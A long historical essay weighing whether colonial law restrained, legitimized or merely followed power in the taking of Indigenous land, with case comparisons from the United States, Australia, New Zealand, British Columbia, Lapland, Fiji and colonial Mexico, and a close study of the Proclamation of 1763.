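If law only legitimized the taking of land, we would expect Indigenous people to have lost about as much land, about as quickly, in places with protective laws as in similar places without them. We would expect peoples who refused to sell to have lost their land anyway, and governments to have enforced boundary lines mainly when trespassers threatened public revenue or other settlers' titles. We would also expect Indigenous sellers under pre-emption to have received less than private buyers were willing to pay, protectors to have spent more time controlling Aboriginal people than prosecuting settlers, and treaty annuities to have stopped once the recipients were too weak to fight.

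A boundary that kept settlers out for thirty years, for example, would seriously weaken the claim that law *only* legitimized the taking of land. So would an annuity that a government kept paying in full to people who could no longer threaten it.

The claim that law was one of the means of taking land could survive such exceptions, because law could help colonizers take land and still sometimes obstruct them. Its supporters need to show instead that losses sped up after a legal change, such as the conversion of customary title into private plots, and that Indigenous people held on longer to similar land that no court or surveyor had yet reached.

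## The view that law followed the balance of power, and comparisons between colonies

Thompson and his critics both treat law as a cause that either slowed the taking of land or helped it along. A third group of writers treats law mostly as a result of the balance of power. They argue that governments respected Indigenous ownership while they had to and rewrote the rules once they were strong enough.

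Thomas Jefferson's letters show the kind of calculation they have in mind. In 1792, as secretary of state, he told a judge in what is now Tennessee that an Indian war was too serious to risk for a few trespassers on Indian land. If there had to be fighting, he thought it fairer and cheaper to make war on the trespassers. Eleven years later he wrote the line Wolfe quotes, about shutting a hand to crush the Indians. The law of Indian title had hardly changed in between, but the United States had grown much stronger.

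### Between contract and conquest

Stuart Banner's *How the Indians Lost Their Land* is the best-known version of this position. Banner places land transfers on a range from free sales to outright seizure, with most falling in between, and rejects the familiar accounts in which Indians either sold their land or lost it by conquest. Where a transfer fell on this range depended on the time, the place and the relative strength of the two sides.

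His idea of power includes control of the law as well as military strength. According to the publisher's summary of the book, force mattered less than "the power to shape the legal framework within which land would be owned." Foner makes the same point about control of the legal system. A tribe that agreed to a sale with no soldiers present could still have had very little choice.

The historian James Oberly (2006), reviewing the book, sets out Banner's three periods, each of which left Indians with fewer options than the one before. Until 1763, English law treated Indians as full owners who could sell to anyone. From 1763 until about the War of 1812, a tribe could sell only as a political body, and only to the Crown or later the United States. After *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823, American law recognized only a right of occupancy.

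Banner argues that the change in 1763 removed a selfish reason for colonists to defend Indian ownership. While colonists bought directly from Indians, a colonist's title was only as good as the Indian seller's. Once titles came from the Crown, landowners no longer needed Indians to have owned the land. Oberly calls the argument subtle and reports Banner's view that the change probably made Indians lose their land sooner. Banner also accepts that the growing settler population would have put pressure on Indian land under any legal system.

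If this is right, law did more than follow the balance of power, because a rule that London made partly to keep the peace weakened Indian owners, regardless of intent. But the balance of power had also shifted in 1763, since France had just lost the war and the Indians had lost a possible ally. The timing alone doesn't establish how much of the damage the new rule caused.

A review essay, *The "Middle Ground" Perspective on the Expropriation of Indian Lands* (2008), places Banner's work between an economic model and a traditional history. Foner is more critical in the London Review of Books, objecting that Banner claims purchase accounted for much more land than conquest but gives no figures. Such figures would be hard to compile because many transfers, like the one after Fallen Timbers, were made by treaty after a military defeat. Andrew Jackson, for example, defeated the Creeks in 1814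 and then imposed a treaty that took much of Georgia and Alabama.

Banner extended the argument to other colonies in *Possessing the Pacific* (2007), which asks why Britain and the United States recognized Indigenous ownership in some places and ignored it in others. The balance of power is part of his answer, but he also considers whether colonizers thought the inhabitants farmed, whether the inhabitants had leaders who could negotiate for large areas, and whether settlers had begun buying land before a colonial government arrived. These factors often go together, since a people with powerful chiefs and large farms could usually also field an army.

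### A struggle over who could judge

Lauren Benton and Lisa Ford, historians of law and empire, look at a different kind of power, asking whose courts and officials had authority over whom. In *A Search for Sovereignty* (2010), Benton describes European empires as uneven patchworks in which governors, judges, companies, churches and local rulers all claimed authority. People with a grievance could take it to whichever seemed most likely to help, and an official who heard their case strengthened his claim to hear later ones.

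Ford's *Settler Sovereignty* (2010) compares Georgia with New South Wales between 1788 and 1836. At first, officials in both places often left Indigenous people to deal with killings among themselves, but this ended within a few years of 1830. Georgia hanged a Cherokee man called Tassel in 1830 for killing another Cherokee on Cherokee land, although the US Supreme Court had agreed to review the case. A New South Wales court declined in 1829 to try an Aboriginal man for killing another, but decided in *R v Murrell* (1836) that it could try such cases.

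The comparison is useful because Georgia had a long history of Indian treaties and New South Wales had none. Both came to claim authority over everyone within their borders at almost the same time, which suggests that treaties made little difference to this claim once settlers felt secure. Treaties may still have affected who held the land. The Cherokees kept a homeland in Georgia until 1838, fifty years after the British landed at Sydney and began taking land there without buying any of it.

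In *Rage for Order* (2016), Benton and Ford argue that the British government used legal reform in the early nineteenth century to control local magistrates, slaveholders and other strongmen across its empire. Protecting vulnerable people gave imperial officials a reason to intervene. On this account, a government might protect Indigenous people sincerely and also gain from it, because each intervention asserted its authority over the colonists. Protection should then be strongest where the central government most wanted to control its own settlers.

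### Raid or trade?

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, built an economic model of the balance of power. Settlers who want a tribe's land can buy it or fight for it. Fighting takes lives, costs money, and may fail, so settlers will buy if the price leaves them better off than fighting would. The tribe compares selling with resisting in the same way.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a valley is worth 100 to each side, the settlers have a 60% chance of taking it by force, and a fight would leave each side 20 worse off, whoever won.

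- **The settlers' limit:** A raid is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to them, so they gain from buying at any price below 60.
- **The tribe's limit:** Resisting is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to the tribe, so it gains from selling at any price above 20.

Any price between 20 and 60 is better for both sides than war. Now suppose the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90%. A raid is then worth 70 to them, so they will pay no more than 30. Resisting is worth −10 to the tribe, so it would do better to give up the valley for nothing than to fight. The two sides may still sign a treaty that includes a payment, but it can be close to zero. Peaceful sales are therefore poor evidence of free consent, since in this model the weaker side sells because it knows what would happen if it refused.

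The model also has to explain why anyone fights, given that a deal saves both sides the cost. One reason is that they disagree about who would win. Let *V* be the value of the land, *p* the settlers' estimate of their own chance of winning, *q* the tribe's estimate of the settlers' chance, and *C* and *D* the costs of fighting to the settlers and the tribe. No price will satisfy both sides if:

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *C* + *D*

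Suppose the settlers put their chance of winning at 60% and the tribe puts the settlers' chance at 30%. The left side is 30 and the right side is 40, so they can still make a deal. But if a federal army does the fighting at the taxpayers' expense, the settlers' cost falls from 20 to zero. The right side drops to 20, which is less than the left, and the settlers start a war they would not have started with their own money.

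Bargains also fail when nobody can enforce them. The American Conservative, explaining the model, points out that the Plains tribes followed the bison herds, which made their land claims harder to enforce and trade with them more costly. It gives more weight to the army that the United States maintained after the Civil War, whose officers' careers and budgets depended on further fighting. In 1866 General Sherman complained that he couldn't see how to make "a decent excuse for an Indian war."

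The historical record broadly follows the model. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reproduces a newspaper account of Anderson and McChesney's counts. United States treaties with Indians far outnumbered battles against them in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next thirty years battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period slightly earlier, at about 1830.

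The last part of this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Treaties stopped because Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, but the government went on making land agreements with tribes under other names. According to American Indian magazine's *1871*, about 368 ratified treaties were already in force or on the books by then. Counts of battles and treaties also don't show how much land changed hands in each, or whether the signers had a choice. They do show that open warfare increased as the United States became stronger, the opposite of what we would expect if wars happened mainly because Indians were able to resist.

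Land prices followed a similar pattern. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992) tested a model of this kind on American treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes the years after 1812 as a buyer's market, in which poverty and pressure from settlers left Indians with little choice but to sell.

### Six hundred treaties, ranked by harshness

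The political scientist Arthur Spirling used the wording of the treaties to test whether legal procedure or relative power shaped their terms. Historians often treat 1871 as a turning point because the president lost the right to make treaties with tribes that year and the House of Representatives gained a say in agreements. If procedure shaped the terms, they should have changed noticeably around that year.

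In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), Spirling assembled almost 600 documents, including rejected treaties and later agreements as well as ratified treaties. Spirling (2014) explains in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* that he converted the documents into computer-readable text and measured how similar the language of each was to that of the others. He then used well-known examples to identify which end of the resulting scale was harsh and which was mild, and tracked the average from 1784 to 1911.

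Spirling found little sign of a change in 1871. The terms had turned harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming economic and military power, particular institutions make little difference to what the other side gets.

This is good evidence that it didn't matter which branch of government negotiated, but much weaker evidence about law in general. By 1871 the tribes had already lost most of their bargaining power, so a change in procedure came too late to help or hurt them much. *Johnson v. M'Intosh* was also decided in the 1820s, and the Indian Removal Act followed in 1830. Because the law became harsher as American power grew, the wording of treaties can't separate the effects of the two.

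In this model, the outcome depends on the value of the land as well as on relative strength. In the late 1830s the government pressed Indian communities in Michigan to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 lived in the state on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales. They were no stronger than the Cherokees, but settlers wanted northern Michigan less than they wanted Georgia, where the soil was good for farming and prospectors had found gold.

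The reverse happened in California, where federal agents signed 18 treaties with Indian nations in 1851 and 1852. The nations gave up about 66.5 million acres and were to keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected all 18 treaties and kept them secret. One of California's senators explained that some of the promised reservations were in mining country, and that the whole US Army could not have kept miners out. The nations lost both the land they had ceded and the land they had reserved, without payment.

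### Australia and Tasmania

Britain bought no land when it settled Australia. In 1785 Joseph Banks, the botanist on James Cook's first Pacific voyage, told a parliamentary committee that there were few inhabitants and that they would probably retreat. He also thought that buying land was unlikely to work, because the inhabitants had wanted almost nothing the British could offer. Banks had seen only parts of the coast, but officials relied on his advice when they planned the colony. The British did not reconsider this plan when they met more people than they had expected.

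Each position has an explanation for this. Aboriginal groups were small and had no single leader who could raise an army or sell a province, so the British could seize land relatively easily. The British also saw no fields, and many of them thought that only farming made land into property. Because British power and perceptions both favoured taking the land, historians can't easily say which was decisive.

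John Batman's treaty of 1835 is a closer test because Batman, unusually, offered to pay. He claimed about 600,000 acres around Port Phillip in exchange for blankets, knives, axes, flour and other goods, with more to come each year. The Aboriginal leaders may well have understood the exchange as permission to visit or share the land. Governor Bourke voided the deal, and the government did not make a better one. It sent a magistrate in 1836 to take charge of the settlers already there, and began selling town lots in 1837. Batman's backers eventually received a £7,000 credit towards buying land from the Crown, but the Aboriginal owners received no payment for the land it sold.

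A balance-of-power explanation fits these events well. By 1835 the British government had no military reason to buy land at Port Phillip, and thousands of sheep were ready to cross from Tasmania. Reynolds's evidence that the Crown was defending its exclusive right to buy is compatible with this explanation, because the Crown kept that right but then had no need to use it.

Tasmania is harder to explain with the raid-or-trade model, which predicts that colonists will be more willing to bargain when conquest is more dangerous. As sheep farmers spread over the island's grasslands in the 1820s, Aboriginal bands attacked farms and killed more than 200 colonists. Governor George Arthur responded by banning Aboriginal people from the settled districts in April 1828 and declaring martial law that November. In 1830 he sent over 2,000 men across the island in a line to drive Aboriginal people out,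 and the men captured two people.

This was mostly because the colonists far outnumbered the Aboriginal people. By 1830 there were more than 20,000 colonists, while war and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population to a few hundred, so the colonists could absorb losses that the Aboriginal people could not. Even so, the war ended partly through negotiation. George Augustus Robinson, who later became Chief Protector at Port Phillip, persuaded most of the survivors to give themselves up, and the government moved about 200 people to Flinders Island in Bass Strait. Only 47 were still alive when it closed the settlement in 1847, although other Tasmanian Aboriginal families survived elsewhere and have descendants today.

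Arthur later told London that failing to make a treaty at the start had been a fatal error. His remark supports the restraint position only indirectly. He believed a treaty would have prevented the war, but he had a motive to blame his predecessors. A treaty signed in 1803, when the colony was tiny, also might not have lasted once sheep farming arrived.

### New Zealand, British Columbia and Lapland

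New Zealand is the best example of law following the balance of power. In 1840 perhaps 80,000 Māori, many with muskets and recent experience of war, faced about 2,000 Europeans. That year Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which promised Māori undisturbed possession of their lands. By 1858 Europeans slightly outnumbered Māori. War over land began in 1860, and confiscation and the Native Land Court followed within five years. The tribes that supported the Māori King kept the government and settlers out of a large part of the central North Island until the 1880s, long after Māori in other districts had lost control of their land.

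But the government still bought most of the Māori land it acquired after it had won the main campaigns. This fits the model if buying land still cost less than war, and it also fits the argument that settlers wanted secure titles. New Zealand's case is evidence against the simplest version of the power view, in which a government stops paying as soon as it can.

British Columbia stopped paying for Indigenous land surprisingly early. James Douglas, who ran Vancouver Island for both the Hudson's Bay Company and the Crown, made 14 treaties between 1850 and 1854, covering about 3% of the island, and then made no more. The sellers kept their villages and fields, along with the right to hunt on unoccupied land and to fish as before. In 1861 the colony's assembly asked London for money to buy more land. The Colonial Office agreed that buying it was important but told the colonists to pay for it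 themselves, which they did not do. Joseph Trutch, the official in charge of land from 1864, cut back many of the reserves and denied that Indians had any title to sell.

If law had simply followed the relative size of the two populations, the treaties should have continued, because Indigenous people still far outnumbered settlers. Vancouver Island had fewer than a thousand settlers in the mid-1850s and many times as many Indigenous people. The gold rush began only in 1858, and the worst smallpox epidemic came in 1862. Indigenous people were still the majority when British Columbia joined Canada in 1871. Supporters of the power view can reply that the Royal Navy's gunboats mattered more than settler numbers on a coast where most people lived in villages by the water. That is a fair point, but the navy was also there in 1850, when Douglas was buying land through treaties.

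The comparison with Washington Territory, just across the border, makes the problem worse. The peoples on either side were similar and often related. Between 1854 and 1856, Governor Isaac Stevens put heavy pressure on those in Washington to sign treaties that gave the United States most of the territory, and a war broke out during those years. American officials used treaties because their government had always acquired Indian land that way and had money set aside for it. In British Columbia the procedure was new and nobody wanted to pay. Legal habit seems to explain why one government bought land and the other did not. It had much less effect on how much land people kept, since both governments left them with small reserves. But the Washington treaties also promised fishing rights, which American courts later enforced.

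Northern Sweden is further evidence that law could change without any shift in military strength. *The Theory and Practice of Indigenous Dispossession in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Tuori 2015) studies the Saami, the Indigenous people of Lapland. For centuries the Scandinavian kingdoms had treated the Saami much like their other subjects, and the Saami could register rights in land. In 1793 a new magistrate in the village of Jokkmokk, tired of Saami families feuding over reindeer pasture, refused to grant an injunction, reasoning that the land belonged to the state. In 1832 the same court gave that reason for rejecting Ingrid Nilsdotter's claim to her late husband's grazing grounds.

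Officials justified the change by reinterpreting a forest law of 1683, which had given the Crown the land outside village boundaries. The Saami had not lost a war, and they had been no greater a military threat in 1700 than they were at the time of the change. Tuori reports that recent historians think politics mainly determined Indigenous property rights and legal doctrine was secondary. He gives more weight to ideas, especially the belief that nomads stood at an early stage of progress and could not own land as farmers did. Demand for land was also growing, as settlers moved north and the state extended its administration. The Saami case therefore fits the power view only if that view includes demand for land as well as military strength.

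### Fiji

Most of Fiji stayed in Fijian ownership throughout British rule. Its leading chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in 1874, after a decade in which European planters had bought or claimed much of the best coastal land. Arthur Gordon, the first resident governor, stopped sales to private buyers. A commission examined the planters' earlier purchases and rejected or reduced many of them. Fijians still owned more than 80% of the country when Britain left in 1970.

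This is easy to explain without giving law much credit. Fiji had only a couple of thousand Europeans, and the price of cotton, their main crop, had collapsed. Gordon had few soldiers and needed the chiefs to govern for him. The recent wars in New Zealand had shown how damaging it could be to upset that kind of arrangement. Sugar planters wanted workers more than vast areas of land, and from 1879 the colony brought them indentured labourers from India, about 60,000 in all. Gordon's policy put those workers and their descendants at a disadvantage, because they could lease land but seldom buy it.

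Two events suggest that the rule also mattered. In 1875 measles killed around 40,000 Fijians, more than a quarter of the population, and left whole districts unable to resist. Epidemics like this often led to a rush for land elsewhere, but in Fiji the ban on sales followed. In 1905 a later governor, Everard im Thurn, allowed sales again, and buyers acquired roughly 100,000 acres, about 2% of the country, before the British government stopped him a few years later. Gordon, by then in the House of Lords, had led the protests against the sales.

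The reopening comes close to the test that supporters of the restraint position need. Neither settler numbers nor Fijian strength changed much between 1904 and 1909, but Fijians lost land while the rule was relaxed and largely stopped losing it when the rule was restored. However, demand for land was modest, and nobody knows whether the rule would have lasted if 100,000 British farmers had wanted to move to Fiji.

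### Royal courts in colonial Mexico

Spain conquered central Mexico in the 1520s and demanded tribute and labour from its people, but it also let them sue. The General Indian Court, which sat in Mexico City from 1592 to 1820, heard complaints from Indigenous villages and individuals against landowners and officials. The historian Brian Owensby describes a delegation from the village of San Miguel Mesquitic that travelled for two weeks, just before 1640, to complain about a Spaniard on the village's communal land. They arrived with the name of a lawyer and an earlier case to use as a precedent.

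Franco-Vivanco (2021), in *Justice as Checks and Balances*, examined when the court was likely to help. He used keywords to classify the archive's records by subject and by whether the ruling favoured the Indigenous side, then compared about 14,000 cases, allowing for differences between provinces and years. Land cases were 11.3 percentage points more likely than other cases to get a favourable ruling, complaints of mistreatment were 3.8 points more likely, and tax cases were 2.9 points less likely.

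He attributes this to the Crown's trouble controlling its own people. Settlers who seized village land became richer and harder to govern, and local officials often took their side. *Justice as Checks and Balances* argues that the Crown opened its courts to Indigenous claims partly to keep watch on both groups. The low success rate of tax cases fits this argument, since a ruling against taxes cost the Crown money. So do nearly 1,900 earlier claims that the historian Lesley Byrd Simpson noted down, in which officials were the defendants in 36% of cases and local elites in 15%.

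The court's advantage for land cases fell from 18.1 points before 1700 to 2.9 points after the Bourbon dynasty took the Spanish throne and began to strengthen the royal bureaucracy. Franco-Vivanco suggests that the Crown may have needed Indigenous complainants less once it had better officials to control local elites. This is what we would expect if law followed the balance of power, although the relevant power was the Crown's power over its own colonists.

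The evidence that favourable rulings improved people's lives is thin. Franco-Vivanco found that provinces with more such rulings were slightly less likely to lose population in the following decade, but the result is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. Classifying rulings by keyword may also miss victories that an archivist did not mention.

*The Legal Origins of Economic Development in Mexico* (Galan 2024) offers a better test of whether the courts mattered. From 1548 colonial Mexico had two high courts, one in Mexico City and one in Guadalajara. The Mexico City court was stronger, with eight judges to Guadalajara's four, more prosecutors and a military escort. Some of the Guadalajara judges also held local political office. Galan argues that the Crown drew the boundary between the two jurisdictions for reasons unrelated to the land or people on either side,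 and before anyone found silver at Zacatecas. Comparing places close to the boundary should therefore isolate the effect of the stronger court.

Using 69,966 court records, he finds that villages on the Mexico City side brought about two more appeals per thousand inhabitants, a quarter above the average. Nearly all the difference came from property disputes. Indigenous litigants there were also 81 percentage points more likely to win appeals, when the average win rate was 47%. A gap that large would mean they won almost every appeal on one side and almost none on the other, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion until other researchers have checked it.

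After independence, villagers on the Mexico City side of the boundary used their colonial titles to defend their land. By 1910 the share of small and medium-sized landholders was 27 percentage points higher there than on the other side. If Galan is right that the two sides were otherwise alike, differences in settler numbers and demand can't explain the gap, and a stronger court helped people keep land for generations.

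That is the best evidence for restraint among these cases, but soldiers and a viceroy backed the stronger court. Its judges could rule against a landowner because the king had more power in Mexico City than the landowner did. Benton's work suggests looking for this kind of rivalry, and *Jurisdictional Havens* (Guardado and Franco-Vivanco 2025) reports a related pattern. Indigenous identity in Mexico was more likely to survive where royal and religious authorities had overlapping jurisdictions and had to compete for people's loyalty.

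Mexico also differed from the settler colonies because its rulers needed Indigenous villages to keep their land. The Spanish Crown drew part of its revenue from Indigenous tribute, which villages could not pay without land. British officials in Fiji likewise depended on Fijian chiefs and villages. In Tasmania and New South Wales, neither the British government nor the settlers needed Aboriginal people to stay on their land.

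### What each position predicts

The power view has a serious weakness because almost any outcome can seem to confirm it. Its supporters can infer how strong a people were from whether they kept their land. To avoid this circular reasoning, they have to measure strength and demand for land independently of the outcome, through settler numbers, troops or crop prices. They also have to accept cases where the law did not follow the balance of power, such as Vancouver Island in 1854. And they have to count a long delay as restraint, even if the law eventually stopped protecting the land.

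| Question | If law restrained the taking | If law only legitimized it | If law followed power | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do terms worsen as the owners weaken? | Only a little | Yes, though the forms continue | Yes, and quickly | The United States in the 1820s fits power and legitimation. |
| When does a government stop buying? | When a lawful rule ends the duty to buy | When titles are secure without it | When seizure becomes cheaper | California fits power. Vancouver Island fits none of the three well. |
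| Can weak owners keep land that others want? | Yes, if officials enforce the rules | No | No, unless another strong party backs them | Tasmania fits power and legitimation. Mexico fits restraint and power. |
| Do similar places with different courts or rules end up differently? | Yes | No | Not if strength and demand are equal | Mexico's court boundary fits restraint. Reserves in Washington and British Columbia fit power and legitimation. |
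| What happens when a protective rule lapses? | The taking speeds up | Little changes | Little changes unless strength or demand has shifted | Fiji after 1905 fits restraint. |

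## Were settlers held back? The Royal Proclamation of 1763 and its American successors

Britain ended the Seven Years' War in 1763 with France's claims to most of the land east of the Mississippi and a national debt of about £146 million, according to Virginia Places' *The Proclamation Line of 1763*. Ministers planned to keep around 10,000 soldiers in North America, at an expected cost of more than £200,000 a year. Another war with Indian nations would cost far more, and colonists kept provoking such wars by settling on Indian land. The historian Woody Holton therefore sees the boundary George III drew that October as a way to save money, and finds little sympathy for Indians behind it.

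The idea of a boundary predated the debt. In 1758 a British army was marching on the French fort at what is now Pittsburgh, and its general needed the nations of the Ohio Valley to stay out of the fight. The historian Matthew Rhoades describes in *Blood and Boundaries* how Pisquetomen, a Delaware chief, made Britain promise in return to respect those nations' hunting grounds.

Officials in London began planning a permanent reserve in May 1763. That same month Pontiac, an Odawa leader, laid siege to Detroit. Nations from the Great Lakes to the Ohio then captured most of Britain's western forts and killed hundreds of colonists. When the news reached London, the Board of Trade, which advised the king on the colonies, urged him to announce the reserve at once. Pontiac's War sped up the Proclamation but did not prompt the planning. The promise of 1758 and the Proclamation both fit the view that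 law followed the balance of power, since the nations Britain was dealing with could still do it serious harm.

### What the king ordered

Teaching American History's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* reprints the land clauses, which contain four orders:

1. Governors could not survey or grant land beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic, roughly the crest of the Appalachians.
2. Nobody could buy, settle or take possession of the reserved land without the king's licence.
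3. Anyone who had already settled there, knowingly or not, had to leave "forthwith".
4. Inside the settled colonies, private people could no longer buy land that Indians still held. If Indians wanted to sell, the governor would buy for the Crown at a public meeting of the sellers.

The fourth order is pre-emption, which the king justified by citing the "great frauds and abuses" of private buyers. In principle, the public meeting made it harder for a speculator to get a deed from one chief in private. But as the only buyer, the Crown could also hold down the price.

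The ban on grants applied only "for the present, and until our further pleasure be known", so readers could see that the line might move. The only penalty the king threatened for squatters was his displeasure. Soldiers could arrest fugitives and send them back to the colony where they had committed their crimes, but no court sat beyond the line. George III had suggested putting the region under Quebec's courts, but the Board of Trade dissuaded him, partly because it expected Quebec's governor to favour French Canadian traders.

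### The Treaty of Niagara

The Anishinaabe legal scholar John Borrows (1997) argues in *Wampum at Niagara* that the Proclamation was one half of a treaty, although it reads like a one-sided order. In the winter after the king issued it, Algonquin and Nipissing messengers carried printed copies to other nations, with strings of wampum, the shell beads that many nations used to record agreements. About 2,000 chiefs from more than 24 nations then met Sir William Johnson, Britain's northern superintendent of Indian affairs, at Niagara in July and August 1764. Johnson read out the terms, gave presents and handed over a large wampum belt. He had already described the promises he meant to make, including that there would be no settlements "contrary to Treaty, or without their permission".

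The nations recorded their own understanding in a belt with two purple rows on a white background. The rows stand for two vessels travelling down the same river, each with its own laws and neither steering the other.

Borrows bases his argument on an ambiguity in the Proclamation. The king promised that Indians would not be "molested or disturbed" on their land, but he also claimed sovereignty and dominion over it. Borrows thinks courts should read the document as the Indigenous nations would naturally have understood it, because they accepted it at Niagara together with belts and spoken promises. Under that reading, it guaranteed their self-government and required Britain to get their consent before settling their land.

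He has good evidence for what the nations believed. Johnson himself objected to a later treaty in which some of them had supposedly accepted "subjection", writing that they never meant anything like it and had no word for it. In 1818 an Anishinaabe speaker held up the 1764 belt at a meeting with British officers and recited the promises that came with it. Colonial commissioners reported in 1847 that Indians had kept a copy of the Proclamation and regarded it as their charter.

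The evidence that Britain gave up its claim to sovereignty is weaker. Johnson had proposed the ceremony as a way to "tie them down" using their own forms, a phrase about the other side's obligations rather than Britain's. The historian J. R. Miller (2013), in *The Royal Proclamation*, questions whether the document deserves its nickname of "the Indians' Magna Carta". Pontiac also stayed away from Niagara, and many of the Shawnees and Delawares, whose country lay closest to the Virginian and Pennsylvanian settlements, were still at war with Britain. Niagara therefore matters most to whether the law left Indigenous people with a claim that a later court might honour, and it did much less to keep settlers out of the Ohio Valley.

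### Evictions at Redstone Creek

British soldiers evicted settlers several times to enforce the Proclamation, but most of the settlers came back. NC Anchor, an online history of North Carolina, therefore overstates the case when it reports that Britain had no means of enforcement.

The best-documented case is Redstone Creek, on the Monongahela River south of Pittsburgh. Even before the Proclamation, the commander at Fort Pitt had forbidden colonists to hunt or settle west of the mountains and had sent a sergeant, Angus McDonald, to remove them. McDonald spent a summer trying and caught some of their horses, but he complained that he could not catch the men. In 1765 a detachment of the 42nd Regiment drove the Redstone settlers out, but they returned as soon as the soldiers went back to their fort. History's *Remembering the Proclamation of 1763* describes one occasion when soldiers burned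 the settlers' huts and escorted them back over the line.

In June 1766 Captain James Mackay took Shawnee and Delaware chiefs with him when he went to warn squatters to leave, so that the chiefs could see Britain meant to keep its word. He told the squatters that if they stayed, Indians would be encouraged to take justice into their own hands. Rhoades thinks the sight of the chiefs probably made the squatters more determined to stay.

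Virginia's government did little to help. General Thomas Gage, who commanded the British army in America, repeatedly offered soldiers to the lieutenant governor, Francis Fauquier, but Fauquier refused to use force against civilians and issued proclamations instead. After several of these, a British Indian agent reported that the number of settlers had doubled. In August 1767, Johnson's counterpart further south, John Stuart, was still using the *Georgia Gazette* to demand that colonists obey the king, as the Adverts 250 Project's *August 12* (2017) records.

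Nobody took a census of the settlers who crossed. Early in 1768 Johnson put the number at Redstone at "above 500 Familys". John Steele, a minister whom Pennsylvania sent that spring to order the settlers off, estimated about 150 families in the settlements around Redstone and the neighbouring rivers. At five people to a family, the two figures give a range of about 750 to 2,500 people. Steele had visited the area, while Johnson was pressing for a new boundary and had a reason to make the old one seem hopeless. Steele carried a new Pennsylvania law that threatened squatters with death if they refused to leave, but the colony does not seem to have hanged anyone under it.

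The Proclamation may even have drawn some squatters west. Speculators such as Washington claimed hundreds of thousands of acres beyond the mountains, but the king had frozen those claims. As Rhoades points out, a poor family could clear a field there without a landowner to evict them, and hope that a later government would accept their claim.

Britain soon cut its spending on enforcement. In April 1768 Lord Hillsborough, the minister for the colonies, ordered Gage to abandon every western post except Michilimackinac, Detroit and Fort Pitt. He also reduced the budgets of the Indian departments and handed regulation of the Indian trade to the colonies. The army also abandoned Fort Pitt in 1772.

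### Moving the line

London moved the boundary in 1768. In October Stuart agreed on a new line with the Cherokees that gave Virginia land as far west as the mouth of the Great Kanawha River. In November Johnson met about 3,000 Indians at Fort Stanwix in New York, where the Six Nations, or Iroquois, ceded their claims south of the Ohio River as far as the mouth of the Tennessee. London had instructed Johnson to stop at the Kanawha. Britain paid a little over £10,000 in goods and cash.

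The Shawnees hunted on much of this land and had not agreed to sell it. Several people at the meeting had money at stake. Johnson was a silent partner in a company that wanted part of the cession, and Virginia's two delegates belonged to companies whose claims the old line had cut off. Colonialism Through the Veil's *How Settlers Were Made in the American Midwest* calls purchases of this kind a "gloss of legitimacy", which is a fair description of Fort Stanwix. Johnson met the Proclamation's requirement of a public purchase from Indians, but the sellers gave up very little of their own homeland.

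Settlement grew much faster afterwards. Pennsylvania opened its share of the ceded land to buyers in April 1769 and received about 2,800 applications on the first day. Macmillan's *Lord Dunmore’s War*, from an American history textbook, estimates that at least 10,000 people had claimed land around Pittsburgh by the early 1770s. These figures cover different areas from Steele's and Johnson's, and the colonies' population was already growing quickly. Still, the rush of applications suggests that many people had been waiting for land they could legally own, and that the old line had delayed them by about five years.

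### What speculators could not buy

The Proclamation could hurt speculators badly even if it failed to stop squatters, because speculators needed titles that courts would uphold, while squatters needed only fields they could defend.

This distinction is central to Holton's account of how Virginia's wealthy planters turned against Britain. They had been collecting preliminary grants to western land since the 1740s. According to Mount Vernon, the museum at Washington's former estate, many of those grants lapsed during the war, and the Proclamation then stopped investors from getting the titles they needed. The Ohio Company, one of the largest ventures, slowly failed after 1763 because of neglect and lawsuits, according to *Ohio Company of Virginia*, a history of the firm.

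In *Letter from George Washington to William Crawford*, written in September 1767, Washington called the Proclamation "a temporary expedient to quiet the Minds of the Indians" and expected it to fall within a few years. He thought anyone who failed to find and mark good land in the meantime would lose his chance. He asked Crawford, a surveyor who lived near the Monongahela, to search for large tracts while pretending to hunt game. Washington would pay for the surveys and secure the titles as soon as the government allowed it, and Crawford would receive a share.

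Washington took the Proclamation seriously enough to plan around it, though his letter is often quoted to show that colonists ignored it. He could not yet get a title, and he worried that officials would censure him and rivals would copy him if the scheme became known. He was right that the rule would not last. Virginia granted him about 20,000 acres along the Ohio and the Great Kanawha in December 1772, nine years after the Proclamation.

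Other speculators waited longer. Hillsborough opposed large new grants in the west even after 1768, and Holton credits Indian diplomacy for much of this opposition. The sale at Fort Stanwix had angered the Shawnees, who called a great council on the Scioto River in 1770 and sought an alliance with the Cherokees. Gage and Johnson feared a general war. If Holton is right, speculators could not get Kentucky partly because the people who hunted there had made it dangerous to grant the land.

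When speculators lost their claims under the ban on private purchases, the land did not go back to its Indian owners. In 1775 Richard Henderson, a North Carolina judge, ignored the Proclamation and bought the Cherokee claim to about 20 million acres, mostly in Kentucky. Virginia later refused to recognize his purchase, but it kept the land and gave him 200,000 acres, 1% of his claim, as compensation.

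### How long Britain's line held

The Proclamation line did little to delay settlement along the Monongahela, where soldiers gave the Indians who lived and hunted there a few months' relief at a time. Kentucky stayed almost free of colonists until 1775, twelve years after the Proclamation, when settlers founded perhaps a dozen towns there. But Virginia's militia had defeated the Shawnees in 1774, and that defeat opened Kentucky more directly than any change in the law.

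The country north of the Ohio is a useful comparison, because the Proclamation covered both banks until Britain bought the southern side in 1768. In 1774 Parliament tried to strengthen the rule on the northern side with the Quebec Act, which extended Quebec's border to the Ohio and finally provided criminal courts that could try trespassers. Rhoades argues that the government also expected Quebec's French property law and its lack of an elected assembly to deter Virginians. The Revolution began before anyone could find out whether the Act would work.

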